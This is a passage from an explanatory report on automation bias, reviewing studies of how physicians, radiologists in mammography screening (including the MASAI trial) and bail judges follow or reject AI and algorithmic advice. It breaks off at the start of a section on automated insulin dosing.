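How far experience protects doctors is less clear. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. The influence of wrong advice fell sharply with clinical training but did not disappear. In the Swedish study, physicians with at least 11 years of experience started with higher scores on the three misleading pictures, but their scores still fell from 56% to 36%. Wrong suggestions also misled experienced radiologists reading mammograms, as the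 next section describes.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Practising doctors often learn later how a patient fared, which might correct misplaced trust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited people online who reported working as doctors, and analysed data from 105 of them in one experiment and 118 in another.

The participants imagined treating a fictitious disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of these patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

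The labels had no bearing on recovery. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both types of patient. In the other, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| Result | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
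| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Physicians who followed the labels changed the evidence they saw. At the treatment rates in the working-drug experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of them got the drug. Anyone who just counted recoveries would have thought the AI was right. Physicians could catch the mistake by comparing the treated patients of each type, who recovered equally often.

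When the drug was useless, about 21 in 30 patients of each type recovered, yet physicians rated it as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients. They may have judged it by the number of patients who took it and then got better, which would be about 16 "highly sensitive" patients and 8 "low sensitivity" ones. Consistent with this, physicians who treated more of the "low sensitivity" patients also rated the drug as more effective for them (correlation 0.57).

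In the working-drug experiment, physicians who considered the classification less reliable, or who viewed AI less favourably in general, followed the labels about as much as the other physicians did.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could have been sensible. Medical training teaches doctors to work within established classifications, and the participants knew nothing about the disease or whether anyone had validated the AI. But they argue that although deference might explain who got the drug, the ratings should still have reflected the recoveries. This is fair, although working out a drug's effect from 60 patients in random order is hard with or without an AI.

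No group in the experiments saw the patients without labels or with labels from a human. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern, although participants were not told that the classification came from an AI. That fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that people are susceptible to wrong information in general.

Evidence from real consultations is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists worked with a chatbot called PreA. The researchers could not tell the clinical notes of assisted and unassisted specialists apart better than chance, which counts against wholesale copying. But nobody planted errors in the trial, so it did not test how the specialists would have responded to a wrong assessment.

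### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tried to reduce the harm by changing how the advice looks. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors for all the physicians. Half of the physicians also saw two cues with the recommendations.

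One cue was a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that the model makes mistakes. The other was a number and a colour rating the particular recommendation. According to the Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each output a figure for its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the three. The colour was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only if it was 100%. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the rating was green.

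Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) across six cases, three with wrong advice and three with right advice. Because this figure combines both kinds of case, it shows that the cues helped more than they hurt, but not whether they made physicians distrust good advice. If the cues had no effect when the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points on the cases with wrong advice. If they led physicians to reject some good advice, the gain on the cases with wrong advice was larger, but the cues could do more harm than good in ordinary use, where most advice is right. Physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the general reminder from that of the specific warning.

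Testing the traffic light with planted errors would tend to hide one of its weaknesses. A researcher's deliberate mistake may be easy for three other models to detect. But models can share mistakes because they are trained on much of the same material, so all three may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. People can also be complacent about the traffic light, since it is itself an automated output. A physician who had learned to rely on it would take orange or green as a reason to stop checking.

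### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to control when the advice appears. A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts quick acceptance, such as making users commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In the earlier work it reviews, such steps reduced reliance on wrong advice, but users tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

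*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Whether a remedy is worthwhile depends on its effect on both. A remedy that makes people reject more advice of every kind reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Doctors need to get better at telling good advice from bad.

The Swedish eardrum study shows that deciding first does not guarantee this. Every participant judged each picture before any advice appeared, but when the first diagnosis was correct and the suggestion was wrong, participants switched to a wrong answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). They switched to the right answer about as often when the first diagnosis was wrong and the suggestion was right, in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). Some of these changes were probably noise, since participants also abandoned 9% of the correct diagnoses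 that matched the AI's suggestion.

Everyone in that study decided before seeing the AI's advice, so it cannot show what deciding first changes. *From Tool to Teammate* randomly assigned clinicians either to see the AI's opinion first or to give their own first. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the other group 82%, which is not a significant difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians had more to lose by keeping their own first answers than by accepting its occasional mistakes.

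*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its clinicians also diagnosed ear images before seeing an AI's suggestion. After seeing it, they corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones. They rejected the AI's suggestion 104 times, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of those cases.

Forcing steps do not always reduce automation bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds that they reduce it more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three different forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

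Explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Across five studies with 731 participants, they reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiology advice with step-by-step reasoning improved physicians' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI. A bare answer added 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. The format may matter because step-by-step reasoning gives physicians something to compare with the image, while a list leaves them to do most of the diagnosis themselves.

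The better the model, the more harm a remedy does if it encourages doctors to overrule it. A JAMA essay of August 2026, summarised in Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it also does better than the two together. In the 2024 trial, the language model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources, but physicians who had access to it scored only two points higher. In both Pakistani experiments, half of the advice was deliberately wrong, which tests how well doctors resist bad recommendations. In the 2024 trial, however, the bigger loss came from good answers that doctors did not use.

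## Radiologists and AI in breast cancer screening

In breast cancer screening, experiments with planted errors, similar to the chatbot trials in Pakistan, found severe automation bias. But a very large trial, in which radiologists used an AI on real patients and researchers followed those patients for two years, found that screening with AI worked at least as well as screening without it.

In screening, women without symptoms have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every year or two. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, which is called double reading. The radiologists recall a woman for further tests if they see something suspicious. In the Swedish programme that ran the trial, radiologists double reading without AI recalled about 2 in 100 women screened and found cancer in about 1 in 200.

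### An experiment with a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI. For each mammogram, the software suggested a category in BI-RADS, a standard system for classifying findings in breast images, and the radiologist then chose one. The category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the software, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

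| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, resisted wrong suggestions better than the others but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with one. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to needless tests for a healthy woman.

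Like the Pakistani trials, this experiment had no unaided baseline, so the gap between the columns overstates the harm. A wrong category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step. Sánchez points out that the AI's error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients.

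### Missed cancers and false alarms

A screening AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested this with a commercial AI and ten British mammogram readers, in a 2026 study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers judged 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with the AI's marks on the images. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of them. The median reader found 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the AI.

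This experiment had an unaided baseline, which Dratsch and colleagues lacked, so the 32-point drop is an estimate of the omission errors that the AI caused. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second in these cases (0.44, against 0.47 unaided). That difference seems too small to explain the drop. Some readers may have looked at the tumour without recognising it, much as the Berlin students opened readings without taking them in.

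The AI's false alarms did not reduce readers' accuracy in this way. In the 14 cases where the AI marked healthy tissue, the median reader correctly cleared 21% of the women unaided and 39% with the AI. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked an area for recall when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI. The AI had given its own marks on that mammogram suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, and these low scores may have reassured the readers. The experiment was small, and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers knew mammography well but had little experience with AI.

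In one study, deciding before seeing the AI's advice seems to have given radiologists little protection from its errors. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and shifted the AI's suggested category by one step in 30% of them. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 34% of cases. Some of the errors in the first group would have happened without any advice, so deciding first may have helped even less than these figures suggest.

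Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates, to 18% and 17%. This fits the evidence that explanations help when checking them takes less effort than solving the problem, because a radiologist can quickly compare a heatmap with the image. However, the heatmaps came in the last of three rounds, after the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice.

Radiologists do not necessarily trust an AI more than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), either an AI or a human gave the first opinion and a radiologist gave the second. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one, perhaps because the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. Overall accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI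 raised more false alarms.

### A trial of an AI that both acted and advised

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.

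The score determined how many radiologists would read the mammogram. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, 2023). The software sorted the mammograms into separate worklists without a radiologist approving each choice. In this role the AI was an acting system, although its action only affected how much human attention a mammogram received.

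The AI also advised radiologists by showing them every risk score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could switch on marks around suspicious areas, but were instructed to read the image first. The riskiest 1% of mammograms carried an extra flag. Radiologists were instructed to recall women with flagged mammograms unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they still made the decision.

Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence the radiologists and designed the trial "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist who knows a mammogram is low-risk should raise fewer false alarms, and one who knows it is high-risk should overlook fewer cancers. The scores were very informative. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 14 of those with a score of 10 and about 1 in 5,000 of those with scores of 1 to 7.

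*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025) reported the cancers found and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., Lancet, January 2026) reported the final results, adding two years of follow-up.

| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
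|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last round. Some interval cancers grow quickly between rounds, and others were already visible on the mammogram. A rise in interval cancers would suggest that radiologists were missing more tumours, either because of the AI or because fewer of them were reading each mammogram.

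The trial established that radiologists using AI could do 44% fewer readings without a large rise in interval cancers. Before it began, the researchers had decided that up to 20% more interval cancers would be acceptable in exchange for less work. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just inside that limit. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce, though Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers.

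Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, which for the AI group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers raises the measured sensitivity without helping patients. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early tumours, and 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, which suggests that most of the gain did not come from harmless tumours. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

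### How the AI's error rate changes the harm

Automation bias only matters when the AI is wrong, so its effect on overall accuracy depends on how often that happens. In the simulated-AI experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right in 79.7% of cases when the AI was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases, so their overall accuracy, calculated as for the prescription aid earlier, was 0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8, or 61.7%. If the AI were wrong in only 2% of cases and the other two figures stayed the same, it would be 0.98 × 79.7 + 0.02 × 19.8, or 78.5%.

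| Radiologists | AI wrong on 30% of mammograms | AI wrong on 2% of mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 61.7% | 78.5% |
| Moderately experienced | 64.4% | 80.2% |
| Very experienced | 71.3% | 81.6% |

These figures are illustrative. The 2% error rate is an assumption, and nobody has measured how the same radiologists would behave at that rate. If inexperienced radiologists would rate 70% of mammograms correctly on their own (an invented figure), using the AI that is wrong on 30% of mammograms would make them less accurate, and using the one that is wrong on 2% would make them more accurate, even though they are equally biased in both cases.

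Radiologists who seldom see the AI fail may well check it less, as students in the Berlin experiments did. This would make little difference to overall accuracy. Even if inexperienced radiologists misread every mammogram that the AI got wrong, their accuracy at an AI error rate of 2% would be 78.1%, only 0.4 percentage points lower.

A more serious weakness is that the sum counts all mammograms equally. Because cancers are rare, an AI can have a low overall error rate and still miss many of them. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers together came to about 8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so an AI that called every mammogram normal would miss every cancer but be wrong less than 1% of the time. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score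 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 45.0% of interval cancers.

The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how many cancers radiologists could have missed because of a strong automation bias. Omission errors can only affect cancers that radiologists would have found without the AI. Double reading found 262 cancers in the control group. If the AI would have scored 12.9% of these below 10, that is about 34 cancers. If low scores had misled the Swedish radiologists as badly as missing marks misled the Nottingham readers, whose detection fell from 71% to 39%, they would have missed about 45% of the 34, or 15 cancers. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, so gains elsewhere could have offset a loss of that size.

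The loss may have been smaller. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists in the AI group found 36 cancers with scores of 1 to 9, usually with only one person reading the mammogram. In the control group, 12.9% of the 203 cancers found by then would be about 26. Most of the 36 scored 8 or 9, for which the AI could still supply marks, so this does not test what happens when the AI gives no warning at all. The comparison is also rough because the AI had not scored the control group's mammograms at the time. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* (2026) that the team is now running the AI on the control group's mammograms to see how it affects radiologists' performance on low-risk and high-risk mammograms.

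The Swedish radiologists also often overruled the AI's alarms. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms carried the extra flag, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. False alarms led to 772 recalls in the AI group and 765 in the control group. Radiologists in a screening programme learn what further tests show after a recall, which may teach them how often an alarm is false. The form of the advice may also matter, because a mark leaves the radiologist to decide what the marked area is, whereas the simulated AI supplied the final category.

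### The AI's two roles, and what happens to skill

Because the AI group received the sorting, the scores and the marks together, MASAI cannot show which of them produced the benefit. The sorting must account for most of the reduction in work, since it removed the second reading for more than 90% of mammograms. It is less likely to explain the extra cancers detected. A meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues suggests that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so removing the second radiologist should on its own have lowered detection.

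Other trials also suggest that the AI's advice increases detection. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which a single radiologist read each mammogram. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI's support and 5.01 without it. In ScreenTrustCAD, an AI replaced one of two radiologists, and the pair found only about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. These studies used different populations and workflows, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Separating the effect of the AI's advice from that of its sorting would take a trial in which one group of radiologists has the AI sort the mammograms but never sees its scores or marks, while another group gets its advice and has two radiologists read every mammogram.

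MASAI tested one AI product, and all the reading took place at one centre. The radiologists were mostly experienced and knew which mammograms the AI had scored. England launched a larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

The trial also ran for less than two years, and radiologists' trust may have changed during it. The AI group's lead in cancer detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have got used to the AI and come to trust it more as they saw its alarms confirmed. Greater trust helps while the AI is right, but Lång and colleagues warned that evidence of the AI's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna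 whom Hall quotes, says that even experienced radiologists might not notice if an update to the AI or the mammography machine changed the AI's performance. She recommends that each hospital regularly test the AI on its own patients' images.

Nobody measured whether the radiologists' unaided skill changed. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide whether to read mammograms from the AI group or the control group, so they got a good deal of practice without AI in about half of their sessions, similar to the periods of manual control that Bainbridge recommended. If using the AI had made them worse at reading without it, the control group's results would also have been worse, and the AI would have looked better than it was. Double reading in the control group found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the analysis of the trial's first 80,000 participants and 5.0 in the full trial. These rates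 show no sign of a large decline, but a small one could go unnoticed.

Routine use of AI would remove this practice unless hospitals kept some sessions free of it. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. It is unknown whether radiologists would lose skill without this practice, but a study of endoscopists, covered later, tested doctors without AI after they had got used to it.

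## Judges shown a risk score before deciding on bail

Doctors in some of the medical studies lost accuracy by rejecting sound advice, and some of the best evidence of this failure comes from studies of bail hearings. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home before trial on a promise to return or must first deposit money as bail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which uses official records to estimate how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, almost all of these courts treat the score's recommendation as advice, and judges often ignore it.

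### The trial in Dane County

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of such a score in real criminal cases. The trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a signed promise to return.

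The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, is based mainly on a person's age and criminal history, and does not use race or gender. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these ratings with local policy to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only in even-numbered cases. Court staff calculated the scores in every case, so the researchers knew what the recommendation would have been even when the judge did not see it. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

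The detailed analyses cover 1,891 people arrested during the first year of the trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation.

| Score's recommendation | Judge imposed cash bail without seeing the score | Judge imposed cash bail after seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
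| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

The judge agreed with the score in 75.5% of the cases where it was available and 69.9% of the cases where it was not, so most of the agreement did not come from seeing the score. Providing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, eliminating about one in five disagreements. Even when shown the printout, the judge rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail.

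The score may matter most when a judge is undecided. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing in which the prosecution asked for $300 cash bail and the defence for a signature bond. The presiding official called it a close call and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond.

The score may also have affected men and women differently. In Imai and colleagues' data, 79% of women received a signature bond without the score and 84% with it, compared with 74% and 72% of men. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

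### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

More agreement with the score is an improvement only if the score is right. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in the published version of their paper, judged each decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond. A mistaken release is a signature bond for someone who goes on to commit a crime. Unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would have committed none. (Unnecessary bail is not quite the same as wrongful detention, because some people pay and go free.)

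Courts can observe mistaken releases but not unnecessary cash bail, because once a judge requires cash bail, nobody can find out what the person would have done on a signature bond instead. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It is harder to solve than the problem of missed cancers in a screening trial, because many of those cancers are found later.

When cases are randomly assigned to come with or without a risk score, researchers can measure how the score changes the amount of unnecessary bail without knowing how much of it there is. Suppose that 75 in every 100 arrested people would commit no crime on a signature bond. Because assignment is random, both groups should contain about 75 such people per 100. If the judge gives signature bonds to 52 of them without the score and 53 with it, the number who get unnecessary bail falls from 23 to 22. If the true total were 80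 instead of 75, the number would fall from 28 to 27, which is still a difference of one person.

The outcomes that Imai and colleagues report can be put through the same steps.

| What happened | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When judges saw the score, mistaken releases were 1.1 percentage points lower. Unnecessary bail was 0.7 points lower, because more people who committed no crime received signature bonds instead. In total, that is about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 fewer mistakes to 5 or 6 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between cases, also found no significant improvement.

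The results for the whole trial were similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the score shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Yet 28% of people committed a new crime in cases with the score and 27% in cases without it. The score also had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

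Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. First, the score did not distinguish well between risky and safe people in Dane County, where those with high and low ratings missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Second, bail seemed to have little effect on people's behavior. The researchers estimate that it would deter only about 5% of arrested people from misconduct, and that the rest would behave the same whatever the judge decided. If so, even a perfect score could not have prevented much crime by improving bail decisions.

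The Dane County trial may not show how judges would respond to a score they received in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) uses the trial to argue that an experiment's design can itself affect how judges respond. For instance, a judge who gets a score for only half of the cases might never come to depend on it. The lawyers also saw the score whenever the judge did, so the trial measured the effect of giving it to everyone in the courtroom.

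### The score without the judge

If a court carried out the score's recommendations automatically, the system would be acting rather than advising, with no judge confirming each decision. No court in the trial did this, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate part of what would have happened if one had.

Replacing the judge with the score changes decisions only where the two disagree. In the group without the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail. The court saw how these people behaved, so it is known whether cash bail would have been unnecessary. In another 89 cases, the judge imposed cash bail although the score recommended a signature bond, and how those people would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. The researchers therefore calculated a range, from the case where none of the 89 would have committed crimes, which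 is most favorable to the score, to the case where all of them would have. Data from the group with the score narrow this range, because there the judge gave signature bonds to more of the people for whom the score recommended them.

Even allowing for this uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did, without clearly reducing mistaken releases. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. For non-white arrestees, following the score alone would also have led to significantly more mistakes in total.

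Whether the score is worse overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let c be the cost of one unnecessary bail, measured in mistaken releases:

total cost = mistaken releases + c × unnecessary bail

The value of c is 1 for someone who thinks both mistakes are equally bad, and 0.2 for someone who thinks a new crime is five times as bad as unnecessary bail. The two versions of the paper give the values of c above which the judge alone is clearly better than the score alone.

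| What the court is trying to prevent | Judge alone clearly better when c is at least |
|---|---|
| A new crime | 1.78 |
| A missed court date | 1.63 |
| A new violent crime | 0.35 |

Below these values, the results are inconclusive. The score alone was not clearly better at any value of c the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. The threshold for violent crime is probably so low because only about 5% of people committed one, so most of the extra bail would have been imposed on people who were not going to commit a violent crime.

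Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this way of counting treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would also commit it after paying bail. If bail deters only 5% of people, many of these "correct" decisions do not prevent a crime.

The researchers also looked for cases when the score would help the judge. Their best rule would show it only for people with fairly high ratings and a flag for violence, and would reduce the rate of mistakes by about one percentage point. They also gave Llama 3, an openly available language model, the same facts that go into the score, and it too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. Current models are much stronger, but a model given only those facts would still lack the police account and the lawyers' arguments.

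### Judges who reject sound advice

The Dane County judge was right to resist some of the score's harsher recommendations. In other courts, judges' overrides seem to have made decisions worse.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges all saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain, and they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. The Dane County judge similarly rejected 11% of recommended signature bonds and 48% of recommended cash bail.

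A lenient judge will see more misconduct (missed court dates or arrests for new crimes) than a strict one, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of people, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the court had released the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. The judge had detained some of those people, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from the cases of judges who released nearly everyone below a given risk rating. They could do this because the court assigned judges more or less by chance.

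About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm at the same release rate. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The remaining 10% or so did better than the algorithm, so a rule against all overrides would also prevent some good ones. Laws that require human oversight of automated decisions rely on overseers who can improve on the algorithm's decisions.

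The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people in later cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider.

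This study and the Dane County trial measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared how well the judges and the algorithm ranked people by risk. In Dane County, the score did worse than the judge partly because it recommended cash bail so often, and a more lenient cut-off might have done better. The city that Angelova and colleagues studied had tested its algorithm on local defendants and updated it several times. Its judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so they had less information than the Dane County judge. The study had no group of judges working without the algorithm, so it does not show whether the advice improved their decisions.

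When New York City judges overrode a risk tool's recommendation, they tended to choose a harsher option. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool predicts only whether people will return to court, and it recommended release without conditions in 88% of cases. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases but only 30% of violent felony cases.

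Judges also followed the tool unequally across racial groups. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release, judges released 26% of Black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants without conditions. The tool made similar recommendations for each group. After Goh and colleagues accounted for differences such as charges and criminal history, the gap between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 percentage points to 9. Judges appeared to count criminal records and unstable housing against people even though the tool had already taken both into account.

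Some of these rejections may have been justified. The main evidence that the advice was sound is that, among people the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every court date. That figure excludes the people judges held, so it has the same selective labels problem. New York law also requires judges to consider factors that the tool leaves out. Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendations, so some apparent overrides may be decisions made without seeing them.

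Judges may also follow or reject advice for reasons other than how accurate they think it is. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released person commits a crime, the judge may expect more blame for having gone against the algorithm's advice than for having followed it.

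## Insulin pumps that warn and insulin pumps that act

Diabetes care allows an unusually direct comparison of advising with acting, because the same glucose reading can either set off an alarm or make a pump change the dose. Judges in the bail studies could consider a risk score and reject it, but a person with diabetes may fail to act on a warning simply because they sleep through the alarm.

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must take it for life. People with type 2 diabetes still make some, but many eventually need more. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. Having none can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within hours. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure, coma or death. Most trials measure "time in range", the share of the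 day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

### From an alarm to automatic dosing

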